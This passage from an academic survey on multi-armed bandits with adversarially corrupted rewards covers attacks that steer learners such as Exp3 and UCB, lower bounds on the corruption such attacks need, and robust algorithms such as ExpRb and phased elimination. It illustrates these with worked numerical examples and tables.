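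Liu and colleagues prove a regret bound of K log T / Δ + C_max/Δ. They describe it as order log T + C_max, which treats the gap Δ as a constant. With a gap of 0.02, the corruption term is 50 times C_max, whereas for Tsallis-INF and BARBAT it is of order C_max regardless of the gap. The proof also requires the step size α to be less than Δ/(μ* − Δ), where μ* is the best arm's mean, so choosing a safe step size requires some knowledge of the gap.

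SAMBA still did best in the simulations that compared BARBAR with the two-copy race. At a corruption of 3,000, its average regret was about 630 with six arms and 3,530 with thirty. The mirror-descent algorithm averaged about 2,040 and 10,190, close to BARBAR's figures. Xu and Li's variant, whose bound lacks the factor K, did worse than BARBAR in both cases, averaging about 4,190 and 14,640.

Liu and colleagues used a step size of α = 0.05 in their main experiments. With thirty arms whose means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, SAMBA's theorem limits α to about 0.035. If they also used 0.05 with thirty arms, SAMBA performed well even though the theorem's conditions were not met.

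Follow-the-perturbed-leader also avoids the optimisation, by adding random noise to the estimated losses and picking the arm with the lowest result. Liu and colleagues list it with the same clean-regret bound as Tsallis-INF, of order C_max + K log T / Δ. Its average computation per round is proportional to K, but the amount can vary widely from round to round.

### Batches and several learners

Many websites update their learner only at intervals, such as once a night. Hu and Chen extended BARBAT to this case and proved what they believe are the first guarantees for corrupted rewards that arrive in batches. When there are few batches, the learner acts on corrupted estimates for longer. With ten batches in a million rounds, the corruption term grows by a factor of about 3 and the rest of the bound by a factor of about 70. Once the number of batches reaches about log T, the algorithm is the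 same as ordinary BARBAT.

Several learners facing the same arms can also share their data. In Hu and Chen's version for V learners, all learners use the same probabilities and broadcast their reward totals at the end of every epoch, which takes only about V log(VT) broadcasts. This lowers each learner's regret by a factor of about V, including the part due to corruption, which falls to order C_max/V. With ten learners and C_max = 1,000, the corruption term is about 100 per learner. An earlier algorithm by Liu, Li and Li (2021) had a corruption term of VC_max, or 10,000. Ghaffari and colleagues (2024) had already reduced this term to C_max/V, but the rest of their bound treats every arm as if it had the smallest gap.

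## Why an attacker who sees the chosen arm can steer any sublinear-regret learner (2020–2023)

Exp3, Tsallis-INF and BARBAT all have bounds on clean regret in terms of C_max, which includes changes to arms the learner does not choose. An attacker who sees the chosen arm can leave the others unchanged, so C_pull is a better measure of how much corruption the attack uses. Measured by C_pull, the corruption needed to ruin a learner is at most about as large as the learner's regret bound. The oracle attack showed this for learners with logarithmic regret on independent rewards. Exp3 is also vulnerable, even though it explores much more and does not rely on independence.

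### Learners with √T regret

Yang and colleagues studied how a strong adversary can attack learners designed for arbitrary rewards. Their theorem applies to any budget-agnostic learner, including Exp3, whose expected regret is of order √T on every two-armed problem. For any γ between 0 and 1/8, some attack with C_pull of order T^(1/2+2γ) raises the learner's regret to order T^(1−γ) with high probability.

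With a million rounds and γ = 0.1, the corruption is about 15,800 and the regret about 251,000, ignoring constants. With γ = 0.01, the corruption is only about 1,300 and the regret about 871,000. A smaller γ therefore lets the attacker cause more regret with less corruption, but it also makes success less certain, as a short calculation with the same exponents shows.

Suppose two arms have independent rewards whose means differ by T^−γ over T rounds. Whenever the learner pulls the better arm, the attacker lowers its reward so that on average it trails the other arm by T^−γ. Each such pull adds T^−γ to the observed regret, which is at most c√T for some constant c, so the expected number of such pulls is at most cT^(1/2+γ). By Markov's inequality, the actual number exceeds cT^(1/2+2γ) with probability at most T^−γ. The attacker changes each of these rewards by at most 1. In every other round,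 the learner pulls the worse arm and loses T^−γ, for a total of about T^(1−γ). Over a million rounds, the Markov bound is 25% for γ = 0.1 but 87% for γ = 0.01.

Yang and colleagues use a mixed measure of regret that differs from clean regret by at most C_pull. Here C_pull is of lower order than the regret, so the theorem also holds for clean regret.

Yang and colleagues' proof compares a problem without an attack to one where an attacker makes the best arm look bad. A learner that often tries an arm that looks bad has high regret when nobody attacks, while one that rarely tries it can be deceived with little corruption. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the proof seemed to omit learners in between, which try such an arm about T/ln T times, but thought this could be fixed. The published theorem covers only learners with √T regret, which cannot try a clearly worse arm that often without exceeding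 that regret.

Yang and colleagues concluded that a learner must at least know that an attacker exists. They left open whether it must also know the attacker's budget.

### Replacing the losses with a template

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, proved that an attacker can steer every no-regret learner to any target arm. The losses lie between 0 and 1, and the environment fixes them arbitrarily in advance. On every such sequence, the learner's regret over T rounds is at most MT^α, where M is a constant and α is at least 1/2 and less than 1. For Exp3, α is 1/2. The attacker sees the chosen arm and its loss, and can replace that loss with any number between 0 and 1 before the learner sees it. The attacker doesn't know the future losses or the learner's algorithm, only α or an upper bound on it.

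Before the first round, the attacker adopts a rule that gives every arm an altered loss in every round. Ma and Zhou call these altered losses a template. When an arm is chosen, the attacker shows the learner the template's loss for that arm.

A bandit learner observes only the chosen arm's loss, so it cannot distinguish an attacked run from a normal run with the template's losses. It therefore chooses each arm with the same probabilities in both, and its regret guarantee holds for the template's losses rather than the true losses in the attacked run.

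The attacks on ε-greedy and UCB in the earlier section adapt to the learner's past choices, so a guarantee for fixed sequences may not apply to the rewards they produce. A template does not depend on anything the learner does, so the attack that uses it satisfies every assumption of the learner's proof. The attack works because the guarantee is true.

The simplest case is a target whose loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, for some ρ above 0. The template leaves the target's loss unchanged and sets the loss of every other arm to 1. The attacker can follow this template without knowing any losses in advance. As in the oracle attack, the regret guarantee then limits the number of non-target choices. Each one adds at least ρ to the regret on the template and at most 1 to C_pull, so the expected number of these choices and the expected C_pull are both at most MT^α / ρ.

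In terms of rewards, this attack replaces every non-target reward with 0, as Rangi and colleagues' crude attack on UCB did. Ma and Zhou show that it works against any learner with a sublinear regret guarantee, even when the losses don't follow a probability distribution.

Suppose the target is one of ten advertisements and has a click rate of 3%. Its loss is 1 whenever a visitor does not click, but the same argument works for expected losses, with ρ = 0.03. Exp3's regret bound over a million rounds is about 6,800, so the nine competing advertisements together get at most about 226,000 page views. If their click rate is 5%, the attacker has to erase at most about 11,300 clicks. UCB's corresponding limit was 829,000 page views. Its bound on page views grows with 1/gap², while Exp3's grows only with 1/gap, so Exp3's guarantee is more useful to the attacker when the target has a low click rate.

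Ma and Zhou remark that their attack, like the oracle attack, needs less corruption and is more effective when the learner has a better regret rate. With M = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the limit on corruption is 2,000 for a learner with α = 1/2 and about 63,000 for one with α = 3/4.

A strong adversary can also steer learners that do well against a weak one. For example, if two arms have click rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the adversary can erase two thirds of the better arm's clicks whenever the learner pulls it, so that its click rate appears to be 0.3. With the resulting gap of 0.3 between the arms, Tsallis-INF has a regret bound of about 290. On average, it therefore pulls the better arm at most about 970 times, and the attacker erases at most about 580 clicks. Exp3's bound of 1,670 allows about 5,600 pulls and 3,300 erased clicks. The clean regret is close to 300,000 for both learners.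 A strong adversary can provably steer Tsallis-INF with fewer alterations than Exp3, even though Tsallis-INF has the better guarantee against a weak adversary.

### Targets that already have the maximum loss

If the target's loss is always 1, raising the other losses to 1 only produces a tie. The attacker also has to lower the target's loss in almost every round, because the learner chooses the target almost all the time.

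Suppose the attacker gives the target a constant lead of g over all other arms. The learner then chooses other arms at most R_T/g times, where R_T is its regret bound, and the attacker changes the reward by at most 1 in each of those rounds. Maintaining the lead adds up to gT in further changes. A smaller lead requires smaller changes, but the learner may take longer to settle on the target. The sum R_T/g + gT is smallest when g = √(R_T/T), which gives a total of 2√(R_T × T). If R_T is of order T^α, this total is of order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3.

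Ma and Zhou reach the same order with a lead that shrinks over time, so the attacker does not have to know T. In round t, the template loss is 1 − t^(α+ε−1) for the target, or the target's original loss if that is lower, and 1 for every other arm, where 0 ≤ ε < 1 − α. A larger ε makes the learner choose the target more often but can require a larger change to the loss in each of those rounds. The best choice is ε = (1 − α)/2. For Exp3, the lead is then t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000.

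The attacker does not need to know whether the target is easy or hard to promote. If the target's loss is always 0.5, this template changes that loss only in the first 15 rounds, when t^(−1/4) is above 0.5. After that, the attack is the same as the simpler one.

### How much corruption such an attack needs

Ma and Zhou also proved a lower bound for attackers who do not know which algorithm they face. Any attack that works on every learner with regret of order T^α needs corruption of at least that order for some problem and some learner. Their example has two arms, with losses of 0 and 0.5 in every round, and the target is the worse arm. The learner is Exp3 with a learning rate proportional to T^−α.

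Let p be the probability that Exp3 chooses the better arm. In each round, p falls on average by at most η × p × (the loss the attacker would show for that arm). Since p starts at 1/2 and must be close to 0 in nearly all rounds for the attack to succeed, the values of p × loss must add up to about 1/(2η). This sum is also the expected total loss the learner sees from the better arm. The arm's clean loss is always 0, so all of this loss comes from the attacker, and the corruption is of order 1/η, which is T^α.

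With two arms and a million rounds, the learning rate η from the first section is about 0.0008, and the attacker needs a corruption of about 600. Lowering η increases the corruption needed, but the learner then takes longer to find the best arm when nobody attacks.

The lower bound matches the total corruption the attack uses when the target's loss stays below 1 − ρ. For harder targets, Ma and Zhou leave a gap between the lower bound of T^α and the attack's T^((1+α)/2). With α = 1/2 and a million rounds, these are 1,000 and about 31,600, ignoring constants.

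They simulated attacks on Exp3 and ExpRb, a variant that Yang and colleagues designed to withstand a total corruption of Φ, where Φ is an input to the learner. Both test problems had two arms. The better arm's loss was always 0, and the target arm's loss was always 0.5 in the easy problem and 1 in the hard one. The table gives averages over ten runs of a million rounds each, with ε = 0.25 in the hard problem.

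| Learner | Easy: target chosen | Easy: corruption | Hard: target chosen | Hard: corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ ≈ 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ ≈ 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Without an attack, Exp3 chose the target in only 1.5% of rounds in the easy problem and 0.8% in the hard one.

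ExpRb resisted the attack better as Φ increased, but its guarantee did not apply in any of these runs because the attacker always used more corruption than Φ. Ma and Zhou acknowledge that their attacker has no fixed limit and uses as much corruption as the learner's behaviour requires. The results therefore show what happens to ExpRb when someone underestimates the attacker, but not that it fails at what it was designed to do.

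The attacker had less control over shorter runs. In the easy problem, it got Exp3 to choose the target in 81.5% of 1,000 rounds, 91.3% of 10,000 and 96.3% of 100,000, using corruption of 185, 872 and 3,670 respectively. Each tenfold increase in T, including the step to a million rounds, multiplied the corruption by between 3.9 and 4.8. That is somewhat more than the factor of 3.2 for exact √T growth, but far less than the factor of 10 for linear growth.

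In the hard problem, the attack uses a sublinear but substantial amount of corruption. The total of 114,000 is 11% of the maximum possible in a million rounds. About 76,000 came from rounds in which Exp3 chose the better arm, and the remaining 38,000 maintained the target's lead.

From these figures, the simulated Exp3 also seems not to have been well tuned. In the easy problem, each choice of the better arm adds 0.5 to the regret on the template, so 14,500 choices add 7,250. The learning rate from the first section keeps that regret to at most about 1,670, which limits the learner to about 3,300 such choices. Steering a better-tuned Exp3 would thus have taken less than a quarter as much corruption.

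### Corruption of the same order as the learner's regret

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result with a simpler argument in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. If a learner's expected regret is at most R_T when nobody attacks, there is a problem on which a strong adversary with C_pull of order R_T/d makes its expected regret linear in T, where d is the dimension of the linear model. The proof uses an ordinary noiseless bandit problem with d arms, so the result also holds for K-armed bandits, with K in place of d.

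The argument begins with an unattacked problem in which arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/4 and the other K − 1 arms always give 1/8. Each pull of another arm adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 8R_T such pulls on average. At least one of those K − 1 arms, which we call arm 2, is therefore pulled at most 8R_T/(K − 1) times on average. By Markov's inequality, the learner pulls arm 2 fewer than 16R_T/(K − 1) times with probability at least 1/2.

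Now suppose arm 2 actually gives a reward of 3/8 and is the best arm. Whenever the learner pulls it, the attacker reduces the reward to 1/8. Each alteration changes the reward by 1/4, so a budget of 4R_T/(K − 1) covers 16R_T/(K − 1) pulls. Until that budget runs out, the learner sees the same rewards as in the unattacked problem and makes the same choices. With probability at least 1/2, the budget never runs out, and the learner loses at least 1/8 in every round in which it does not pull arm 2.

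With ten arms, a million rounds and Exp3's regret bound of 6,800, the attacker needs a budget of about 3,000 to force an expected clean regret of at least about 61,700. A weak adversary with a C_max of 3,000 could raise the clean regret to at most 12,800.

The theorem assumes a regret bound only for unattacked problems, whereas Ma and Zhou assume one for every sequence of losses. The proof uses only the learner's regret on one problem with gaps of 1/8. If that regret is logarithmic, corruption of order log T is enough for the attack, whatever the learner's worst-case bound. However, the theorem shows only that a bad problem exists. The attacker can hide a good arm that the learner rarely pulls, but it cannot promote an arm of its choice in every problem.

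This also answers a question that Yang and colleagues left open and that one of their reviewers had raised. Every learner with sublinear R_T has linear regret on some problem when C_pull is of order R_T. Because that budget is itself sublinear, no learner can keep its regret sublinear against every sublinear budget, even if it knows that an attacker exists.

A learner can, however, withstand a limited attack budget if it accepts higher regret when there is no attack. Suppose a site with ten advertisements wants to be safe against a C_pull of 10,000 over a million page views. By the argument above, its worst-case regret without an attack must be at least about 22,500. Otherwise, an attacker with a budget below 10,000 can cause an expected regret of about 60,000. He and colleagues note that a learner with regret of order T^0.75 on clean rewards may still have sublinear regret when the corruption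 exceeds √T.

Zuo cites a simpler form of the theorem, in which an attacker can cause linear regret with a budget of the same order as the unattacked regret. Zuo infers that sublinear regret is impossible against a strong adversary and that researchers should measure robustness in some other way. This is correct if the adversary may use any sublinear budget, but not if the budget has a known limit that is small compared with T.

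### Why the bound R_T + 2C_max still holds

The inequality from the first section bounds Exp3's clean regret by R_T + 2C_max. In the easy simulation, the attacker changed the losses by a total of 14,500, but the clean regret was about 493,000. The inequality doesn't give a useful limit under either of the two ways to count the corruption in this attack.

One option is to treat the template as the sequence of altered losses, so that R_T applies. As in the oracle attack, C_max then includes the rounds in which the learner did not choose the better arm. C_max is 1,000,000, and the inequality allows a regret of more than 2,000,000.

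The other option is to count only the losses the attacker actually changed. C_max and C_pull are then both 14,500, so clean and observed regret differ by at most 29,000. But the altered sequence depends on which arm the learner drew, so R_T no longer limits the observed regret. In this sequence the better arm's total loss is 14,500 and the learner's is about 507,000, so the observed regret is also about 493,000.

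Knowing the learner's choice matters less here than it seems. A weak adversary sees all the clean rewards before the draw, so it can set each arm's reward to what a strong adversary would show if the learner drew that arm. The learner then sees the same rewards, and C_pull is also the same. The strong adversary's only advantage is that it does not have to alter rewards the learner never sees.

The relevant guarantee therefore depends on what uses up the attacker's resources. A click-fraud bot acts after seeing the advertisement, but its owner has to send it without knowing which advertisement will appear, so C_max is at most the number of bot visits. To raise Exp3's clean regret to 100,000 with ten advertisements and a million page views, the owner would need at least 46,600 visits. Someone who can edit the click records before they reach the learner uses resources only on the edits, so C_pull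 is the right measure for that attacker.

### Low regret does not rule out steering

Robust algorithms are designed to keep clean regret low, but an attacker may only want to promote a particular arm. If that arm is worse than the best one by a fixed gap Δ, low clean regret also limits how often the learner chooses it, because each choice adds Δ to the regret. This limit disappears when the gap is small. Ma and Zhou give a two-armed example in which one arm's loss is always 1 and the other's is always 1 − 1/√T. A learner that chooses the worse arm in every round has a regret of only √T.

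With a million rounds, the two arms' losses are 1 and 0.999 per round, so always choosing the worse arm gives a regret of 1,000. Exp3's regret bound for two arms is 1,670, so the guarantee would hold even if the learner never chose the better arm. The same can happen with advertisements. If the best of ten has a click rate of 5% and another has 4.5%, showing the second to all of a million visitors loses 5,000 clicks, which is less than Exp3's bound of 6,800.

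Even a weak adversary can exploit this in the two-arm example by showing a loss of 0.95 for the worse arm and 1 for the better one in every round. Exp3's regret on these losses is at most 1,670, and each choice of the better arm adds 0.05 to that regret, so Exp3 chooses the worse arm in at least 96% of rounds. The adversary needs a C_max of 50,000. The clean regret is below 1,000, so an operator who monitored only regret would see nothing wrong.

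Ma and Zhou also describe two products with equally high click rates. A fair recommender would show both equally often, but the seller of one wants it to appear every time. If the attack succeeds, the site loses no clicks and has zero regret, although the other seller loses all exposure. Ma and Zhou leave open how to defend a learner against an attacker with this goal.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, prove a similar result for platforms that choose, for instance, which creator's video to show each viewer. They call an algorithm fair if it gives one creator a higher probability than another only when the first creator's expected reward for that viewer is higher. When two creators are equally good for a substantial share of viewers, an attacker can corrupt early observations of those viewers and make a fair algorithm favour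 one creator in a number of rounds proportional to T. The total corruption grows only as a power of log T, and the regret bound keeps its order because either creator is a best choice for those viewers.

This result supports the point about equally good arms, but it is narrower than the steering theorems. It applies to Zhang and Wang's fair algorithm for rewards that vary smoothly with the viewer's characteristics, and to an earlier two-armed algorithm of the same type, not to every no-regret learner. The attack causes unequal treatment among some viewers but does not make the learner choose one arm in nearly all rounds. Zhang and Wang also show that a similar amount of corruption can cause linear regret in their fair algorithms if the attacker targets viewers for whom one creator is clearly better.

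## Algorithms for an attacker who sees the chosen arm (2020–2025)

No learner can keep its regret sublinear against every sublinear budget of a strong adversary, but some learners can withstand a limited budget. The algorithms for the weak adversary are a poor starting point. The race, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF all draw arms at random, and a weak adversary cannot predict the draw, so much of its corruption falls on rewards the learner never sees. A strong adversary sees which arm was drawn and can use its whole budget on rewards the learner observes.

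### How small probabilities magnify corruption

Exp3 and Tsallis-INF divide each observed loss by the probability of drawing the arm that produced it. Suppose the learner draws a certain advertisement with probability 1/100. If an attacker erases one click on it, the advertisement's estimated total loss rises by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains why only a strong adversary can exploit this. A weak adversary alters the reward before the draw, and the learner observes the alteration with probability 1/100, so each unit of corruption raises the estimate by 1 in expectation. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the advertisement, then raise the estimate by 100 with one unit of corruption.

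BARBAR has the same weakness, although it does not divide by probabilities. In the earlier example, a weak adversary with a corruption budget of 100 lowered the average reward of an arm pulled 100 times by only about 0.01. A strong adversary with the same budget can remove nearly all the reward from those pulls, which lowers the average to about zero.

A learner can either correct its estimates for this effect or stop relying on random draws. Yang and colleagues corrected the estimates in 2020, for clean rewards that are arbitrary but fixed in advance.

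### ExpRb

Yang and colleagues' algorithm ExpRb is a version of Exp3 that gives an arm extra credit when its probability falls to a new low. The user sets a parameter Φ to the largest budget the learner should withstand. For each arm, the learner also keeps a number q, which starts at 1 and follows the arm's probability downwards but never rises. In each round, it does the following:

1. It computes the arms' probabilities from their weights as in Exp3, but mixes in a small share γ of uniformly random choice, so that no probability falls below γ/K.
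2. It draws an arm, which had probability p, and observes reward r.
3. If p is below the arm's q, it sets a bonus b = Φ(1 − p/q), or 1 if that is smaller. It then lowers q to p or to (1 − 1/Φ)q, whichever is higher. If p is not below q, the bonus is 0.
4. It adds (r + b)/p to the arm's estimated total reward and updates the arm's weight.

Suppose Φ is 1,000 and an arm's q is 0.1 when the learner draws it with probability 0.099. The formula gives 10, so the bonus is 1. If the visitor clicked and an attacker erased the click, the learner records (0 + 1)/0.099, or about 10.1, the same value Exp3 would have recorded for the click without the attack. Without the attack, this learner records twice that amount. The arm keeps getting a bonus of 1 for about ten draws at this probability, by which time q has reached p.

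The bonuses add up to roughly what an attacker can remove. Each time q falls, the arm's estimated total gains at least Φ(1/q_new − 1/q_old). Over several falls the intermediate terms cancel, so an arm whose q has dropped from 1 to its current value has gained at least Φ/q − Φ. An attacker whose budget is at most Φ can remove at most Φ/q from the estimate while the arm's probability is q or higher. While the probability is still below q, the bonus is 1, which offsets the largest possible alteration. The bonuses therefore offset all but at most Φ of the damage. Yang and colleagues' lemma says they offset all of it, but the regret bound has the same order either way.

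The bonuses also raise the estimates of bad arms, which costs the learner some reward. A bonus is never larger than Φ ln(q_old/q_new), and q cannot fall below γ/K, so each arm's bonuses add up to at most Φ ln(K/γ). The division by p does not increase this cost, because the learner draws the arm only with probability p. When Φ equals the attacker's budget, Yang and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

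√(KT log K) + K × C_pull × log T.

With two arms, a million rounds and Φ = 1,000, γ is about 0.0012, and the learner awards bonuses totaling at most about 14,900 whether or not anyone attacks.

### Elimination with a known budget

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) again assumes random clean rewards and uses elimination. The learner pulls the surviving arms in rotation, so an attacker gains nothing by seeing which arm comes next. The learner widens its confidence intervals by C_pull/n, as in Lykouris and colleagues' defence against a weak adversary.

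Wang and colleagues prove that the learner drops an arm with gap Δ after at most about

64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C_pull/Δ

pulls of it, with probability at least 1 − δ. Each pull costs Δ, so regret is at most of order

(the sum over suboptimal arms of log T / Δ) + K × C_pull.

The proof bears out Lykouris and colleagues' remark that corruption adds only about C per arm to the regret, not C/Δ.

The proof's constants overstate the regret in the running example, which has means of 0.9 and 0.6, a million rounds and δ = 0.01. If the learner knows the budget and the attacker spends all of it lowering the better arm's rewards, clean regret is about 740 for a budget of 100, 4,000 for a budget of 1,000 and 33,000 for a budget of 10,000.

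#### Why the factor K is unavoidable

Wang and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better than order K × C_pull against a strong adversary, even if it knows the budget. Their proof follows Bogunovic and colleagues' 2021 proof for linear rewards.

Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 0.2 and the others always give 0. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the attacker changes the reward to 0, which uses 0.2 of the attacker's budget. A budget of 1,000 covers 5,000 such pulls. In the first 25,000 rounds, the learner can pull at most four arms more than 5,000 times each. It sees only zeros from the other six, whichever arm is good, so it can't tell from these rewards whether the good arm is among them. If it is, the learner loses 0.2 in at least 20,000 rounds, or 4,000 in total. With K arms and a budget of C_pull, the loss is about C_pull × (K/2 − 1). This doesn't depend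 on the gap between the good arm's reward and the others', because a smaller gap lets the attacker hide the good arm for longer.

If the learner picks arms at random, a weak adversary would have to alter the rewarding arm's reward in all 25,000 rounds, which requires C_max = 5,000. For two arms, the formula gives zero, but the simpler argument with two identical-looking arms still shows that a loss of order C_pull is unavoidable.

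### The limit when the budget is unknown

Against a weak adversary, Tsallis-INF and BARBAT add only a multiple of C_max to their usual regret, without knowing C_max. Wang and colleagues show that no comparable guarantee is possible against a strong one. Suppose a learner's regret is at most of order T^α + C_pull^β on every problem and for every budget, where α is at least 1/2 and less than 1. Without an attack, its regret is of order T^α. By He and colleagues' theorem, there is then a problem on which corruption of order T^α makes its regret linear. Putting C_pull = T^α into the bound gives

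T ≤ constant × (T^α + T^(αβ)).

Since α is less than 1, this can hold for large T only if αβ ≥ 1, that is,

β ≥ 1/α.

A learner with regret of order √T on clean rewards therefore needs a corruption term of at least C_pull², and one with regret of order T^(3/4) needs at least C_pull^(4/3). If its regret on clean rewards is only a power of log T, as for Tsallis-INF with fixed gaps, no power of C_pull is large enough. For bounds of the form T^α × C_pull^β, the same substitution gives β ≥ 1/α − 1.

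### Three ways to manage without the budget

The simplest approach is to guess a corruption budget G and run elimination with intervals widened to allow for it. Regret is then of order √(KT) + KG, up to logarithms, as long as C_pull is at most G, with no guarantee beyond that. Wang and colleagues suggest G = √(T/K), which keeps regret at order √(KT). They describe this as better by a factor of √K than the K√T bound that He and colleagues' method gives for ordinary bandits. But that bound covers budgets up to √T, and if G is raised to √T, the bound for elimination also becomes K√T.

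Wang and colleagues consider a fixed guess too rigid in practice, especially when the actual corruption is small. Their phased elimination reduces the assumed budget as the run goes on:

1. In each phase, the learner pulls all surviving arms equally often. Each phase is twice as long as the one before.
2. It widens the intervals for an assumed budget of √(T/K) in the early phases. Later it halves the assumed budget from phase to phase, down to 1 in the last.
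3. At the end of the phase, it compares the arms on that phase's rewards alone and drops those that are clearly worse.

With two arms and a million rounds, the assumed budget is 707 for nine phases, then 512, 256 and so on. If the true budget is 100, the assumed budget falls below it in the thirteenth phase, when the learner pulls each arm 4,096 times. From then on, the attacker may be able to make the learner drop the best arm, but only if the other arm is nearly as good. If this happens in the thirteenth phase, the other arm's mean reward can be lower by at most 2 × 100/4,096, or about 0.05. The remaining 984,000 rounds then add at most about 48,000 to the regret.

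The general argument has the same form. If the true budget first exceeds the assumed one in a phase of length L, the best surviving arm is worse than the best arm by at most about 2K × C_pull/L. The phases double while the assumed budget halves to 1, so the rest of the run is about C_pull times as long as L. The loss is therefore of order K × C_pull², and the whole bound, up to logarithms, is

√(KT) + K × C_pull².

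This satisfies the limit β ≥ 1/α with equality, since α = 1/2 and β = 2.

The third method runs about log₂ T copies of elimination, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each copy stops eliminating once it has pulled the surviving arms T/K times, then pulls them equally often. A second learner treats the copies as arms and tries to find the one that earns most, ideally the copy with the smallest assumed budget that still covers the attack. With a known budget, a copy's regret is of order √(KT × C_pull), up to logarithms. This bound is worse than √(KT) + K × C_pull for any budget that matters, but its form gives better results when the second learner has to choose among copies.

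Wang and colleagues use two existing algorithms as the second learner. CORRAL, which was designed for combining bandit algorithms, gives a bound of order K × C_pull × √T. Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3 whose guarantees hold with high probability, gives one of order √(K × C_pull) × T^(2/3). Both match the limit for bounds in which the factors multiply. The proof applies a general lemma about model selection and does not cover whether an attacker could mislead the second learner, which also draws at random. This is a real concern for such methods. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that COBE, another method for selecting among learners with different assumed budgets, requires the adversary to fix its corruption before the draw.

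### What the bounds tolerate over a million rounds

The table applies these formulas to two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the figures allow only rough comparisons. "None" means that the formula exceeds 1,000,000, the most any learner could lose, or that the budget is larger than the guess. For the two selection methods, the column without an attack uses C_pull = 1 because their formulas would otherwise give zero.

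| Learner | No attack | C_pull = 100 | C_pull = 1,000 | C_pull = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, budget known | 1,400 | 1,600 | 3,400 | 21,400 |
| Elimination, guess of 707 | 2,800 | 2,800 | none | none |
| Elimination, guess of 10,000 | 21,400 | 21,400 | 21,400 | 21,400 |
| Phased elimination | 1,400 | 21,400 | none | none |
| Selection with CORRAL | 2,000 | 200,000 | none | none |
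| Selection with Exp3.P | 14,100 | 141,000 | 447,000 | none |

ExpRb with a known budget has the same figures as the first row, except for its factor of log T. Here log T is about 14, which would raise the corruption term for a budget of 10,000 from 20,000 to about 280,000.

Guarantees are much stronger when the learner knows the budget. With a budget of 1,000, the bound for such a learner is 3,400. Of the three adaptive methods, only selection with Exp3.P has any guarantee at this budget, and that guarantee allows a loss of almost half the maximum.

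The fixed guesses compare well with the adaptive methods. Phased elimination has a worse bound than a guess of 707 for budgets between about 27 and 707, and neither has a guarantee beyond that. A guess of 10,000 has a far lower bound than selection with Exp3.P for budgets of 100 and 1,000, and it still has a guarantee at 10,000. The C_pull² term that Wang and colleagues call tight is tight only among bounds that are sums of powers of T and C_pull. The proof of the limit uses only the budget at which regret becomes linear, so regret could still be low at every smaller budget, as it is with a fixed guess. Any advantage of the adaptive methods must therefore come from their behavior in practice, on problems easier than the worst case.

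These results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' impossibility theorem, under which a budget-agnostic learner with √T regret has nearly linear regret against some sublinear budgets. The bound for phased elimination is sublinear only while C_pull grows more slowly than √T. The attacks in the theorem use a larger budget, of order T^(1/2+2γ), at which C_pull² exceeds T and the bound no longer limits regret. Selection with Exp3.P has a sublinear bound for budgets up to order T^(2/3), about 10,000 in this example, ignoring the dependence on K. But its bound on clean rewards is also of order T^(2/3), so the theorem does not cover it.

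### What tolerance costs when nobody attacks

He et al. prove a lower bound on the worst-case clean-reward regret of any learner that tolerates a given corruption budget, and they show that guessing the budget achieves this bound in their more general linear setting. A learner that guesses a budget of R_T/K has regret of order R_T, up to logarithmic factors, against every attack within that budget, and no learner with the same worst-case regret on clean rewards can tolerate a budget of a higher order.

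In the two-arm example with a gap of 0.3, plain elimination has a regret of 264 on clean rewards. With intervals widened for a corruption budget of 10,000, the learner needs about 75,000 pulls of each arm before it drops the worse one. Its regret is then about 22,400 even without an attack, or 7.5% of the loss from always pulling the worse arm. If the attacker uses the whole budget, regret rises only to about 33,000, so the wider intervals account for most of it.

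An operator therefore has to judge how likely an attack is. If attacks are rare and the run is short, the wide intervals may cause more loss than they prevent. An operator who expects someone to edit the click records may prefer a sure loss of 22,400 to a possible loss of 300,000.

### Weak and strong adversaries compared

The next table compares the best rates described so far for random clean rewards, up to constants and logarithms. The first column of rates uses C_max and the second uses C_pull.

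| | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra regret, budget known | C_max | K × C_pull |
| Budget unknown, regret logarithmic on clean rewards | log T / Δ, summed over arms, plus C_max | impossible for any power of C_pull |
| Budget unknown, one worst-case bound for all budgets | √(KT) + C_max | √(KT) + K × C_pull² |
| Budget that can make regret linear for a learner with clean regret √(KT) | order T | order √(T/K) |

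Wang and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that an attacker who sees the draw can do K times as much damage with the same budget, but the two budgets are measured differently. If a learner spreads its pulls evenly over K arms and an adversary lowers one arm's reward by the same amount in every round, K × C_pull is about equal to C_max, so the factor K comes from how the budgets are measured. The difference in the other rows is more fundamental, because an attacker who sees the draw can cause linear regret for a learner that does not know the budget, with total corruption that becomes a negligible fraction of T as T grows.

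### Wang and colleagues' experiments

Wang and colleagues simulated ten arms with click rates from 0.9 to 0.45, in steps of 0.05, over 200,000 rounds. The attacker used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB until it had used up a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000. The results are averages over ten runs for each setting.

Among learners that did not need to know the attack budget, the multi-layer race had sublinear regret without an attack but did poorly at a budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. Phased elimination did better than the fixed guess of √(T/K) when there was no attack, as intended. Of these learners, only the selection methods had sublinear regret at 9,000. Among learners that were given the budget, elimination with widened intervals had sublinear regret at every level, while the two-copy race did poorly under attack.

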